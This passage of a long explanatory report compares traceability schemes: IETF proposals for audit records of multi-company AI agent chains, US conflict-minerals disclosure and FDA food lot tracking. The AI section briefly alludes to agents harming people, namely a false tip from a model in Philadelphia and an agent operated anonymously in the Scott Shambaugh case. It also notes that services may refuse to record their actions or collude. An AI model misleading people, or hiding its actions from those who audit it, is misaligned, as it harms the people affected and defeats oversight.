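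Kühlewind and Birkholz state that the plan doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what it did, or of operators who all collude. In the order example, a reseller that wants to hide its host would have a reason to refuse. The engineer Kieran Sweeney raised another gap on an IETF mailing list, asking for guidance on chains in which some services use cookies, API keys or their own session tokens instead of OAuth. The September version of the plan still bases delegation on OAuth, although many organisations use shared API keys for their agents.

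Kühlewind requested a "birds of a feather" session, which IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic. The IETF declined the request on July 6 without giving a reason in its public history. Kühlewind and Birkholz revised the architecture in September, and the session took place at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco.

The IETF agenda set aside 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and draft charter, and barred presentations of particular solutions. Speakers covered consumers, companies' cloud systems and the auditing of audio and text. The session was due to end with questions to the participants and next steps, but it isn't clear how the participants answered. Such a session can't create a working group, because the IETF's leadership has to approve a charter first. The architecture is still an individual draft, which expires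 in March 2027 unless its authors renew it.

### Short retention, hidden internals and volume

A record is useful only if it still exists when somebody asks for it. In 2025, OpenAI by default deleted API customers' prompts and outputs after 30 days, and it kept none for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip in Philadelphia. If that model had belonged to an outside customer whose data was deleted after 30 days, the host's copy would have been gone before anyone looked. Some laws set minimum periods for keeping logs, but they don't cover every company in a chain.

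One reply is to separate the text from the proof. Kühlewind and Birkholz want record formats that let a company register only a hash and keep the text elsewhere. A model host could then delete a translation after a month and keep a small signed record for years, while the translation firm stored the text. In a dispute, the firm would produce the text, and checking it against the hash would show whether the host had released it. This fails if both delete the text, because nobody can recover a text from its hash. Short outputs are also at risk of being guessed. Anyone who held the record of a one-word answer could hash "400", "4,000" and other likely answers until one matched, unless the host had mixed in a secret random value first.

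Some protocols deliberately let agents hide their workings. A2A's specification lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, so agents can cooperate without revealing their reasoning, plans or tools. This protects trade secrets and lets a company change suppliers freely, but the wholesaler may never learn that the research agent used an outside translator.

Investigators can still do a good deal without seeing the agents' internals. The most important records between companies show what went into an agent, what came out and under whose authority it acted. In Liu and Yu's live test over A2A, the verifier checked all 30 co-signed outputs without access to the second agent's reasoning. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a company could replace the names of earlier participants with a code before sending a record outside, and keep the key in its own storage. After an incident, an auditor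 could use the key to identify those participants, but only if the company had kept it and handed it over.

Labels take far less space to store than content. For their stress test, Mishra and Sharad assumed between 200,000 and 2 million delegations a day, with 20 to 500 events in each. At 588 bytes per event, that comes to between about 2.4 GB and 588 GB a day, not counting prompts or outputs. A large company could store even the higher figure. Content takes more space partly because an agent such as Codex sends its whole growing prompt to the model at every step. Storing only what is new at each step avoids most of that repetition. Recording a random sample of tasks would save more space, but the sample would probably omit the one order in thousands that went wrong.

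### The privacy of the people behind the agents

More detailed records of what agents do also reveal more about what people want. Flanagan (2026) wrote about this in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* after attending the November meeting. A browsing history might show that a person visited several airline websites. An agent's instructions might show that the same person needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs under a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The interaction records in the AUDIT plan would hold this kind of detail.

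Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let different services link a person's activities. A service may need proof that an agent has authority to book a flight, but it can often check this without knowing who granted it. Identifying software as an agent needn't identify its user, though the information companies exchange to trust the agent could make the user identifiable.

Kühlewind and Birkholz accept much of this. The common identifier that lets an auditor join records also lets services track a user across them. The links between records reveal the size and shape of a task, and even a receipt for a hash reveals that something happened at a particular time. Their suggested remedies include encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it, and giving each service a different identifier for the same task.

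The more a remedy protects privacy, the harder it makes tracing. If the five companies in the order example each had a different identifier for the valve task, they couldn't match their records unless somebody kept a list of which identifiers belonged together. Whoever holds that list controls the investigation, and somebody has to decide what harm is serious enough to justify opening the list. When a company uses a code to hide earlier participants, the plan leaves the key with the side where the task originated. That is reasonable if that side is a wholesaler with a reputation and a legal address, but Scott Shambaugh would have had to ask MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator for the key.

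## Conflict minerals: asking suppliers about their suppliers

The wholesaler in the order example can question only the research firm and must rely on it to question the next company. Every year since 2014, more than a thousand companies have tried to trace metals in much the same way, because US law requires them to report on the origin of the tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold in their products. Lawmakers call these "conflict minerals" because armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) make money from them, for instance by charging miners for access to a mine. Phones and computers contain tin in their solder and tantalum in their capacitors.

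### What the rule requires

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a July 2010 financial reform law, ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to write a disclosure rule. The SEC adopted the rule in August 2012, and companies first filed in 2014. Congress hoped that publicity would cut the armed groups' income and push them towards ending the conflict. According to The Journalist's Resource, the law doesn't stop anyone from buying minerals from conflict areas. Companies only have to report what they find.

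The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed the rule from the beginning. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The company works out whether it makes products, or hires others to make them, that need any of the four minerals.
2. If so, it conducts a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" to find out whether the minerals may have come from the DRC or one of nine neighbouring countries. Scrap and recycled metal are exempt.
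3. If it has reason to think they may have, it carries out due diligence, a closer investigation of the source and of the companies that handled the minerals on the way.
4. It files a short disclosure, Form SD. If due diligence still points to the ten countries, it adds a longer conflict minerals report on what it did and found.

The SEC set a flexible standard for the second step. The inquiry must be "reasonably designed" and made in good faith. A company can meet this standard with reasonably reliable statements about which facilities processed its minerals and where those minerals came from. From the start, the rule has let companies rely on other people's checks. A company may believe a facility's statement if a recognised industry group has designated the facility conflict-free after an independent audit.

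The rule originally also made companies identify products that they had not found to be "DRC conflict free". In April 2014, less than two months before the first filings were due, an appeals court held that this requirement violated the companies' right to free speech. SEC staff then told companies that they did not have to label their products, and that they needed an outside audit of their due diligence only if they chose to call a product conflict-free. In 2023, only seven of 1,017 companies filed such an audit, and none of the 100 filings that GAO sampled used the label.

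The few existing audits receive little scrutiny. The law required the Department of Commerce to assess their accuracy, but GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) found that the department had not assessed any of the ten audits filed in the first two years. Department officials said they lacked the expertise. The department later reviewed the 19 audits from 2016, then stopped to wait for the SEC to revise the rule. In February 2026, the department told GAO it had taken no further action.

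### The questionnaire and the smelter

Suppose a laptop maker buys circuit boards from an assembler, which buys solder from a second company, which buys tin from a smelter. The laptop maker sends the assembler a questionnaire, the assembler passes it to the solder company, and the solder company names the smelter. Most companies use the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, a questionnaire from an industry body called the Responsible Minerals Initiative. GAO estimates that 95% of the companies that filed in 2023 surveyed their suppliers, and that 93% of those used the template.

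The questions stop at the smelter because smelters mix ore from several sources, so the finished metal can no longer be traced to a particular mine. Audits also concentrate on smelters because there are far fewer of them than mines or manufacturers. A Congolese official estimated that the DRC alone has 4,000 to 5,000 mines for the four minerals, and a single manufacturer may deal with about 1,000 suppliers.

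In the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, one of the largest audit programmes, independent assessors examine how a smelter is managed and where it buys its ore. The programme publishes a list of the facilities that meet its standards, and the laptop maker compares that list with the smelters its suppliers named. An estimated 79% of companies used information from an audit programme in 2023.

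Many suppliers answer for everything they sell instead of for the parts a particular customer bought. If a solder company buys from five smelters, it may name all five, although only one supplied the tin in a particular laptop. With three such solder companies in its supply chain, the laptop maker could end up with a list of 15 smelters and no way to know which ones supplied its tin. Some distributors refuse to answer because they did not make the part. In 2023, 42% of the companies that ran a survey reported that some suppliers had not replied, and 43% of all companies reported incomplete or inaccurate answers.

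Smelters treat the origin of their ore as a trade secret. Some audit programmes therefore tell manufacturers only whether a smelter buys from high-risk or low-risk countries. Others publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit, so a manufacturer can't match a country to a smelter. Some smelters have withdrawn from audits, saying that many of their direct customers are not subject to the SEC rule. Manufacturers can drop them, and one company reported removing every smelter that failed to meet the programme's standards. But a company several tiers away has to persuade the suppliers in between to switch smelters, which industry representatives described to GAO as slow and difficult.

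### What the filings show

To see how well this worked, GAO read a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings from 2023 and sorted them by what each company reported. The results apply to all filers, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. They show only what companies claimed, because GAO was not checking whether the companies had complied. The table combines these results with the estimates for earlier years.

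| Year of filing | Companies filing | Made a preliminary finding of origin | Could not determine origin at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | 30% | 67% |
| 2015 | 1,283 | 49% | 42% |
| 2016 | 1,230 | 49% | 41% |
| 2017 | 1,165 | 53% | 34% |
| 2018 | 1,117 | 56% | 27% |
| 2019 | 1,083 | 50% | 36% |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 58% | 29% |
| 2021 | 1,021 | 66% | 31% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 51% | 41% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 63% | 33% |

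The remaining companies gave no clear answer. The largest improvement came in the second year. Later year-to-year changes are hard to interpret with a margin of error this wide, but the 14-point rise between 2015 and 2023 is statistically significant.

A preliminary finding can be very vague, such as that the minerals may have come from the DRC or a neighbour, without identifying the country or the mine. The 63% in 2023 consists of 47% who thought their minerals may have come from the ten countries, 15% who thought they had not, and 1% who used only scrap or recycled metal.

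Due diligence produced fewer answers than the preliminary inquiries. An estimated 94% of companies carried it out, including many that had reached no preliminary finding. Of the companies that did, 62% (about 58% of all filers) reported that they could not determine whether their minerals came from the ten countries. Another 33% concluded that the minerals may have come from there, and 5% were unclear. None ruled out the ten countries. About one company in six had initially ruled them out or attributed its minerals to scrap, so due diligence evidently failed to confirm some of those first answers.

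There is also no clear trend in these final results. GAO's earlier report found that 67% of companies could not determine the source after due diligence in 2015, and GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023) reported 53% for 2022. The share rose to 62% a year later, but sampling alone could produce a change of that size.

Companies have made even less progress in determining whether their minerals financed armed groups, the question that led Congress to act. In 2015, about 97% of those that did due diligence could not tell. In 2023, 15% reported that they could, and all of them said their minerals had not benefited armed groups. The absence of any reported link in the sample is some reason to doubt the method, although companies that can trace their minerals this far may also be the ones that avoid risky sources.

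Each filing in the series falls into a single category. A company with one supplier out of a thousand that didn't respond may count the same as a company with hundreds of them, so the percentages could hide progress within companies. There may be no further figures to settle this, because the law required GAO to report on the rule only until 2024, and the October 2024 report was the last in the series.

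### Which companies fail to trace their minerals

Outside reviewers judged the first filings more harshly. *Digging for Transparency* (Global Witness and Amnesty International, 2015) found that almost 80% of the companies it analysed had failed to do the minimum the law required. *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains* (Sarfaty, 2015) found that only about 7% of the companies it examined had strong due diligence measures. For *The Conflict Minerals Experiment* (2016), Schwartz reviewed more than 1,300 filings and closely read those of more than 200 S&P 500 companies. He concluded that the filings held too little information for the law to work as intended, and blamed the law, the SEC's rule and the companies' efforts.

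Poor effort is only part of the explanation. Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, asked what distinguishes companies that can vouch for their supply chains from those that can't. They note that spreading production over many separate firms can cut costs but makes it harder for a company to monitor working conditions and the sources of its supplies. In GAO's 2023 sample, an estimated 66% of companies named complex supply chains or a lack of information about individual products as a difficulty.

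Company representatives told GAO that the largest buyers have enough purchasing power to make suppliers cooperate. A big manufacturer has more suppliers to question but a better chance of getting each one to answer. A small company with a complicated product also has many suppliers to question, but less purchasing power to make them answer.

### What it cost and who paid

In a letter to the President opposing the rule, the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) write that companies have spent an estimated $709 million and six million staff hours. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* article from August 2015, so the estimate can cover at most the first two rounds of filings, although the letter presents it as a running total. If it covers only the first round, it comes to roughly $540,000 and 4,500 hours per company.

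It is unclear from the letter whether the estimate includes suppliers' costs. Much of the work falls on suppliers, who don't file anything with the SEC but must answer questionnaires from many customers. The standard template keeps this work manageable because a supplier can fill it in once and send it to everyone, which is partly why customers receive answers about products they never bought.

Inspecting mines costs money too, and many are remote or dangerous to reach. Under a regional certification system, a mine that meets all the standards gets a "green" rating, which inspectors must renew each year. According to a Congolese official, inspection teams reached only about two-thirds of the country's small-scale mines between 2017 and 2021.

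Miners may have lost the most. In September 2010, two months after the law passed, the DRC's president banned mining in three eastern provinces for about six months. In April 2011, a coalition of electronics companies stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals had not funded the conflict. GAO cites a 2023 study by the economist Jeffrey Bloem, which found that employment fell by 42% to 51% at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines it covered. Bloem suggests that losing their income gave some miners more reason to join armed groups.

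The easiest way for a manufacturer to answer the questionnaire is to stop using minerals from the region. In 2015, Rwanda's mining minister, who had an obvious interest in sales, described the result as an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one, as quoted in the letter from the House Financial Services Committee. The filings since then suggest that any boycott was incomplete or temporary. The share of companies whose first inquiry suggested that their minerals may have come from the ten countries rose from 29% in 2015 to 47% in 2023, though better information could explain part of the rise.

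### Tags on the wrong bags

A smelter audit is only as reliable as the smelter's evidence of where its ore came from. For tin, tantalum and tungsten, that evidence often comes from a "bag-and-tag" scheme. Workers at an approved mine bag the ore and attach a numbered tag, which stays with it until export. The auditor checks the paperwork the smelter has kept, and the manufacturer sees that the smelter passed.

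The easiest way to cheat is to put an approved mine's tag on a bag of ore from somewhere else. Every later record will then be in order, because the smelter did buy tagged ore, the auditor did find matching documents, and the laptop maker did copy the smelter's name correctly. GAO warned in 2016 that smelters rely on documents that are open to fraud, and that each stage of processing adds another opportunity for it.

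In April 2022, the campaign group Global Witness reported that this was happening in ITSCI, the tin industry's scheme and the most widely used of its kind. According to GAO's summary of the report, the scheme had permitted ore from unapproved mines in North and South Kivu, including some that armed groups occupied, to receive tags from approved mines. The United Nations experts who monitor the conflict have separately described the same basic method of fraud, reporting that smugglers use traceability schemes' documents to bring illegal ore into the official trade. It is harder to establish how much the people running the scheme knew.

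The schemes do detect some problems themselves. One organisation that helps trace minerals in the DRC, Rwanda and Burundi logged 1,613 alleged incidents in a single year. They ranged from broken procedures and bribery to attacks by armed groups, and the organisation classed 159 as highly serious. A high count could mean the scheme works badly or its monitoring is thorough. Either way, a manufacturer that sees only a smelter's name on a list of approved facilities won't learn about these incidents.

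Tagging also depends on who controls the territory. In December 2023, the UN experts reported that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, where armed groups interfered widely with mining. By June 2024, they found that groups including M23, a rebel movement that Rwanda supports, controlled the territory's mineral trade. Some of the ore was going to Rwanda, whose recorded tantalum exports had risen by 50% in a year.

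allAfrica's *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (2026), which reproduces a Global Witness summary from June 2026, puts the amount of smuggled conflict coltan (the ore of tantalum) at more than 2,000 tonnes. It came from mines at Rubaya, which produce 15% of the world's tantalum, and reached consumer products despite the industry's checks.

The SEC rule is poorly suited to catching this fraud. Rwanda is one of the nine neighbouring countries, so a manufacturer gives the same answer, "may have come from the DRC or a neighbour", whether the ore was mined in Rwanda or smuggled in from the DRC. Only the due diligence stage could distinguish the two, and at that stage the manufacturer again relies on the tags.

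Laboratories can check an ore's origin without relying on paperwork. Ore carries traces of the rock around it, so they can compare a sample with a reference sample from the mine on the label. Some in the industry also favour blockchains, shared databases whose entries are very hard to alter later, but some of the people GAO interviewed pointed out that a blockchain would also preserve false tags.

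### Why gold escapes most easily

Gold is worth far more per gram than the other three minerals, so a smuggler can carry a valuable load in a pocket. It is also easy to separate from rock and melt, which removes the clues to its origin. Much of it goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where the SEC rule does not apply.

Honest exporters are also at a disadvantage. In 2021, the non-governmental organisation IMPACT estimated that taxes, fees and transport for legally exported small-scale gold came to 12% or 19% of its value, depending on the province. Neighbouring countries charge less. The UN experts reported in 2019 that most of the DRC's small-scale gold was smuggled through those countries, usually to Dubai. The US aid agency USAID put the illicit trade at more than a billion dollars a year.

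A survey by the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, gives some idea of the difference this makes. Its researchers visited 829 mines in the eastern DRC between January 2021 and April 2023. Armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfered at 55% of the small-scale gold sites. They also interfered at 35% of the sites for the other three minerals, even though that part of the trade has had tags for years.

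In 2021, the refiner Metalor and the University of Lausanne presented a "geoforensic passport" for gold, which compares the composition of a shipment with a profile of ore from the mine it supposedly came from. The test could expose a false label, but only on gold that someone submits for testing, so it would miss gold sold directly to a buyer who doesn't check where it came from.

### Tracing minerals and reducing violence

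A rule could improve tracing without making anyone in the eastern DRC safer. GAO tested the law's effect on violence by comparing territories it was likely to affect strongly with territories it was likely to affect less, using data from July 2004 to December 2022. Territories were placed in the first group mostly because they had small mines in a known conflict zone or fell under the 2010 mining ban. Neither the number of violent events nor the chance of having any fell in the first group relative to the second.

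Violence appears to have spread around gold mines. In the average affected territory with gold mines, at least one violent event was 43% to 95% more likely in a given month than before the law. GAO found no similar spread around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. Like earlier studies, it attributes the difference to armed groups moving to gold, the mineral that buyers could trace least.

GAO printed the SEC's strong objections with the report. The analysis dated the effect of the rule from July 2010, when Congress passed the law, although the SEC adopted the rule two years later and companies disclosed nothing until 2014. The law also covered the whole region, so no territory was truly unaffected. M23's first rebellion, in 2012 and 2013, was concentrated around the city of Goma. If violence rose in the affected territories for reasons like that rebellion, the model could wrongly attribute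 the increase to the law.

GAO replied that companies and governments had begun to act as soon as the law passed, that its method followed four peer-reviewed studies, and that further tests had barely changed the results. The reply is reasonably convincing about the dates, since the mining ban and the electronics boycott did come before the rule. It is less convincing about the comparison, because without a group of territories unaffected by the law, nobody can be sure how much violence there would have been otherwise. The finding that violence did not visibly fall is therefore more reliable than the finding that the rule helped to spread it.

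The two agencies also stress different findings from the same study, by Bok Baik and colleagues (2024), which looked at the period after companies began to file. The SEC stresses the finding that conflicts in mining regions fell by about 35% relative to other regions. GAO stresses that conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines but more likely in those with an average number of gold mines. Both results are compatible with the rule having reduced conflict where minerals could be traced and shifted some of it elsewhere.

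The State Department reported in 2017 that tracing schemes had led to reforms that reduced the presence of armed groups around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. In a 2020 study, households near mines with such schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers but did not feel more secure. Industry representatives credit the rule with making manufacturers learn about their supply chains and giving them a reason to drop suppliers who won't cooperate.

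Experts on the DRC told GAO they would never have expected a disclosure rule alone to reduce violence much. Armed groups also make money from roadblocks, kidnapping, timber and taxes on farmers. M23 earned an average of $27,000 a month from people carrying goods through one border crossing to Uganda, and even perfect tracing of all four minerals would not have reduced that income.

### Enforcement since 2017

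In April 2017, after the final court judgment on the labels, SEC staff announced they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped due diligence and the conflict minerals report. The statement doesn't bind the commission, which could still enforce the whole rule. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, confirms the relief was still in effect. Companies still have to make the country-of-origin inquiry and file Form SD.

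*Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End*, from the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that most companies kept attaching the full report despite the relief, partly because nobody was sure how to apply it. An estimated 79% of filers did due diligence in 2015, before the relief, and 94% did in 2023. Some manufacturers keep asking their suppliers because they fear losing business if they stop. But these percentages cover only companies that file, and the number of filers fell by almost a quarter between 2014 and 2022. Mergers and companies leaving the stock market explain some of the fall, but industry representatives told GAO that other companies may have stopped filing because they expected no penalty.

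Opponents in Congress now want to end the rule. According to *To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to repeal certain disclosure* (2026), on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a repeal bill in January 2026. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 30 to 24 a week later, and it has been on the House calendar since March. On June 2, Huizenga and the committee's chairman, French Hill, sent President Trump the letter that quotes the $709 million, asking him to terminate the rule or, failing that, to revise or waive it. They argue that the rule drives American companies out of Central Africa and leaves the minerals to China.

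The two requests rest on different legal grounds. The President can terminate the rule once armed groups no longer benefit directly from the mineral trade. That would be hard to claim eight days before Global Witness's report on Rubaya appeared. A revision or waiver needs only a finding that it serves national security, and a waiver can last up to two years.

No change to the rule had followed by early December 2026, but American pressure on the trade was taking other forms. *Congo Minerals Flow as US Presses Rwanda* (Diarra, 2026) reports that the United States has imposed sanctions on Rwanda's defence ministry while deals for Congolese copper and tin are reaching American buyers. Copper is not one of the four minerals, but tin is, so a listed manufacturer that uses the tin in its products will still have to ask where it came from.

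## Food traceability: recording each hand-over of a lot

Food rules make each company that handles the food record its own hand-overs, whereas conflict minerals rules make the company at the end of a supply chain ask its suppliers where their materials came from. If people fall ill, investigators collect the food companies' records. Tracing works much better when these records identify the batch, or lot, that changed hands. US law has required basic records since the 2000s. A stronger rule that requires lot tracking was adopted in 2022 but has not taken effect.

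### One step back, one step forward

Under the older US rule, based on a 2002 law against bioterrorism, most food companies must record where each delivery came from and where it went next. A distributor must record which packer sold it a case of tomatoes and which shop bought the case, but not which farm grew the tomatoes. Farms and restaurants don't have to keep these records.

Investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) start a traceback from several places where people who fell ill had eaten or shopped. They ask each place for its suppliers, then ask those suppliers for theirs, until the paths meet. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026) gives an example with two restaurants and a grocery store, supplied by a network of 15 companies. One restaurant had bought from two distributors. One distributor led straight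 to a grower, while the other led through a repacker and a packer to a different grower. Only the first grower also supplied the other restaurant and the grocery store, which made it the likely source.

Each step takes time, because investigators can't question a company until its customer has named it. Investigators also have more paths to follow if a company can't tell its suppliers' goods apart. The older rule requires only manufacturers, processors and packers to record a lot number, and only if one exists. A distributor may therefore know that three packers sent it tomatoes in the same week, but not which packer's tomatoes went to which shop.

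### The 2009 test

Auditors at the US health department's Office of Inspector General tested the older rule by trying to trace food they had bought in shops (*Traceability in the Food Supply Chain*, 2009). They bought ten kinds of food, including eggs, flour, tomatoes and bagged leaf vegetables, in each of four metropolitan areas. They asked the shop who had supplied each product, then asked that supplier the same question, and so on until they reached a farm, the border or a company that gave no answer. A product counted as traced only if every company could provide information about that specific item or its lot, and no more than ten farms had contributed to the lot.

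| Result | Products | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Traced through every stage | 5 | Three cartons of eggs, a yogurt, a bottle of water |
| Only the likely handlers identified | 31 | A bag of flour |
| Some likely handlers unknown | 4 | A tomato, a bag of ice, a fruit juice, a bottle of water |

The eggs were easy to trace because all three cartons had gone directly from a farm to a shop. The yogurt's chain was longer, with four companies and four farms.

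For the 31 products in the middle row, most companies could only estimate which deliveries might have included the item. Such an estimate can include companies that never handled the product and miss some that did. For one bag of flour, the storage company had to list every farm that had delivered wheat in the previous harvest season. Of the 37 facilities that bought directly from farms, 15 mixed goods from more than ten farms, and almost half of those mixed goods from 100 or more. A manager at a grain store estimated that contaminated grain from one farm could put millions of bags of flour at risk.

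Many companies weren't following even the older rule. Of the 118 that had to keep records, 70 failed to provide all the required contact details, and a quarter of the managers who answered the question didn't know the requirements existed. None of the 21 retailers interviewed recorded lot numbers, though the rule didn't require them to.

The 40 products don't represent the whole US food supply, and the auditors couldn't check whether companies had named all their suppliers. Leaving one out would have made a product look easier to trace, so actual traceability may have been worse. But companies might search their files harder during an outbreak than for an audit.

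### Romaine lettuce in 2018

In spring 2018, romaine lettuce contaminated with *E. coli* made at least 240 people ill in 37 states. According to *Shiga Toxin-Producing Escherichia coli Infections Associated With Romaine Lettuce*, 104 of them went to hospital and five died. To trace the lettuce, the FDA and its partners had to collect and review hundreds of records. This was complicated partly because some records were on paper or handwritten, according to Food Safety Magazine.

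The first public warnings came in April, but at the end of May FDA still saw no obvious point where the paths it was tracing met. Only one path led straight to a single farm. It started at a prison in Alaska that had served whole heads of lettuce, which nobody had processed or mixed with lettuce from other farms. The traceback eventually identified 36 fields on 23 farms in the growing region around Yuma, Arizona. Apart from the Alaskan case, FDA could not determine which of those farms, or how many, had shipped contaminated lettuce.

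Better records would have produced that list sooner, but might not have made it much shorter. Investigators found the outbreak strain in an irrigation canal in the region, so several farms could have received the bacteria from the same water. In that case, the paths would not have converged on one farm even with perfect records. During a traceback, investigators can't easily tell a widespread source from poor record-keeping, because both produce many paths that don't converge.

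A separate romaine outbreak followed in the autumn. FDA and state officials started from six places that had served or sold the lettuce and traced it to 14 distributors and 17 farms in California. Academic researchers cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated that the outbreak cost between $276 million and $343 million, including lettuce that growers and shops couldn't sell. Growers whose lettuce is safe also lose money, because a warning has to cover every farm that investigators can't rule out.

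### The Food Traceability Rule

Congress had ordered a stronger rule years earlier, in section 204 of the Food Safety Modernization Act, signed in January 2011. FDA missed the deadlines, two advocacy groups sued, and the final Food Traceability Rule appeared in November 2022. FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* explains how it works:

1. The rule applies to foods on a Food Traceability List, which FDA drew up by scoring foods on factors such as past outbreaks and the severity of the illnesses. The list includes leafy greens, tomatoes, melons, many cheeses, eggs, nut butters and much seafood. Products that contain a listed food in the same form, such as bagged salad, count too.
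2. Companies make a record at each "critical tracking event". These events are harvesting, cooling, initial packing, the first receipt on land of food from a fishing boat, shipping, receiving and transformation. Transformation includes mixing, repacking and relabelling.
3. Each record contains "key data elements", such as the date, place, quantity and supplier. The exact set depends on the event.
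4. The company that first packs the food gives the lot a code, and every later record must include it. Only a company that transforms the food may replace the code with a new one. For seafood from a boat, the first company to receive it on land assigns the code.
5. Companies must give FDA their records within 24 hours of a request, or within another reasonable time that FDA accepts. During an outbreak, most must also supply a spreadsheet that investigators can sort.

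The older rule also has a 24-hour limit. The main changes are that the lot code has to be passed on with the food and that many farms and restaurants have to keep records. Records must also identify the company that assigned the code, so an investigator who finds the code at a shop can contact that company without first questioning the distributors in between.

Small producers and shops are exempt, along with some lower-risk foods. FDA estimated that the exemptions cover 63% of produce farms but only 1% of the produce sales that would otherwise fall under the rule.

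### A lot of lettuce from field to shop

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two farms sell romaine to a processor that makes bagged salad. Each case holds 10 kg.

| Event | What happens | Lot code |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting and cooling | Farms A and B each record the field, date and quantity | None yet |
| Initial packing | Farm A packs 600 cases and farm B packs 400 | A-17 and B-42 |
| Shipping and receiving | The farms and the processor each record the delivery | A-17 and B-42 |
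| Transformation | The processor chops and mixes the lettuce into 40,000 bags, and records how much of each lot it used | P-88 |
| Shipping and receiving | The bags go to a distributor, which sends 500 of them to a shop | P-88 |

The sale to a shopper isn't a tracking event, so the records end at the shop. If a customer falls ill after eating the salad, the shop's records give the code P-88 and the name of the processor. The processor's records connect P-88 to A-17 and B-42, and the packing records connect those codes to two fields. Under the older rule, an investigator would have had to start with the distributor, which might have listed every processor that delivered salad that week.

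The records can't separate leaves that have been mixed, so any bag may contain lettuce from both farms, much as an AI agent's summary may merge several sources into one answer. If inspectors find the bacteria at farm A, the recall has to cover all 40,000 bags, even though farm B grew 40% of the lettuce. The processor could make recalls smaller by making smaller lots from fewer farms, but it would have to stop and clean its equipment more often.

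### Estimated costs and early pilots

In its economic analysis of the final rule, FDA estimated costs of about $570 million a year and health benefits of about $780 million a year. These are central estimates, and each range runs from under $100 million to more than $2 billion. The rule covers about 484,000 establishments, so the central cost averages roughly $1,200 each per year, although a large distribution centre would pay far more than a small farm.

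FDA's estimate of the health benefits assumes that the rule would cut traceback time by 83%. If the benefits rise in proportion to the time saved, the rule would have to cut traceback time by at least 61% for the health benefits to match its cost. FDA counted savings from narrower recalls separately, so with those included, a smaller cut could be enough to cover the cost.

Early pilots give limited support for such a large improvement. In 2011 and 2012, the Institute of Food Technologists worked with more than 100 organisations on mock tracebacks of tomatoes and three ingredients in processed foods. It found that existing systems could support some tracing, but companies lacked a common vocabulary and a standard set of records.

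The best-known result comes from Walmart, which worked with IBM on a shared database for tracing mangoes. Walmart's staff took six days, 18 hours and 26 minutes to trace a packet of sliced mangoes to its farm without the database, and 2.2 seconds with it. The second figure excludes the work of entering the data beforehand, and the pilot covered one product from suppliers that had agreed to take part. Frank Yiannas, who led Walmart's food safety work at the time, moved to the FDA in late 2018 and oversaw the drafting of the rule.

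### The distributors' objection

Lots are hardest to keep apart in distribution centres. A pallet may arrive with several lots on it, and workers often refill a shelf before the previous lot has gone. Distributors told FDA that they would have to scan every case to know which lot went to which shop, and that this might be too expensive. Congress has prohibited FDA from requiring companies to track individual cases, but distributors argue that tracking lots would force them to do much the same.

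FDA's *Identifying Additional Flexibilities for Satisfying the Food Traceability Rule's Lot-Level Tracking Requirement*, a 2026 discussion paper, considers two alternatives. A distributor could record a range of lot codes that a shipment might contain, or its software could infer the codes from when each lot arrived and the order in which staff pick cases. Under the second alternative, the distributor would also list other possible codes. FDA has not decided on either, and asks whether a range should be limited to two or three codes.

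Both alternatives would bring back some of the guesswork that the auditors faced in 2009, and the harm would depend on the outbreak. Suppose each shop's records list three possible lot codes. If all the patients bought their salad at one shop, investigators would have to trace three lots instead of one. If the patients used three shops and only P-88 appeared on every list, investigators could narrow the search to that lot, provided that a single lot caused all the illnesses. Comparing the lists would help much less if lettuce from many farms carried the bacteria, as may have happened in spring 2018.

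The discussion paper also covers distributors that open a case to send a customer a few items, because individual items seldom carry the code printed on the case. Shops that make sushi in one kitchen and send some to nearby branches find it impractical to record each transformation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), participants at a June meeting broadly supported the rule's goals but spent much of the discussion on practical problems like these.

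Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents outbreak victims, thinks flexibility about lot codes would defeat the rule's purpose. In *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, Marler (2026) calls the code the only element of the rule that shortens a traceback. That slightly overstates the case, since restaurant records and sortable spreadsheets should also save time. But without the code, investigators would again have to guess which delivery a product came from.

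### The delay to July 2028

Companies originally had until January 20, 2026, to comply. In March 2025, FDA announced it intended to give them 30 more months, and in August it proposed the new date, July 20, 2028, in *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*. Even companies that were nearly ready had worried about the original deadline, because they would depend on data from partners that weren't ready. The Food Institute's *FDA Delays Food Traceability Rule, Industry Rejoices* reports that two grocery trade groups welcomed the delay.

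In November 2025, Congress barred FDA from using money from that year's funding law to administer or enforce the rule before the same date. In the same provision, Section 780, Congress also told FDA to meet companies every quarter and look for more flexible ways to track lots. In their reports, the House committee called for four pilots to test whether tracebacks would work if restaurants, shops and warehouses recorded no lot codes, while the Senate committee insisted on full enforcement by July 2028.

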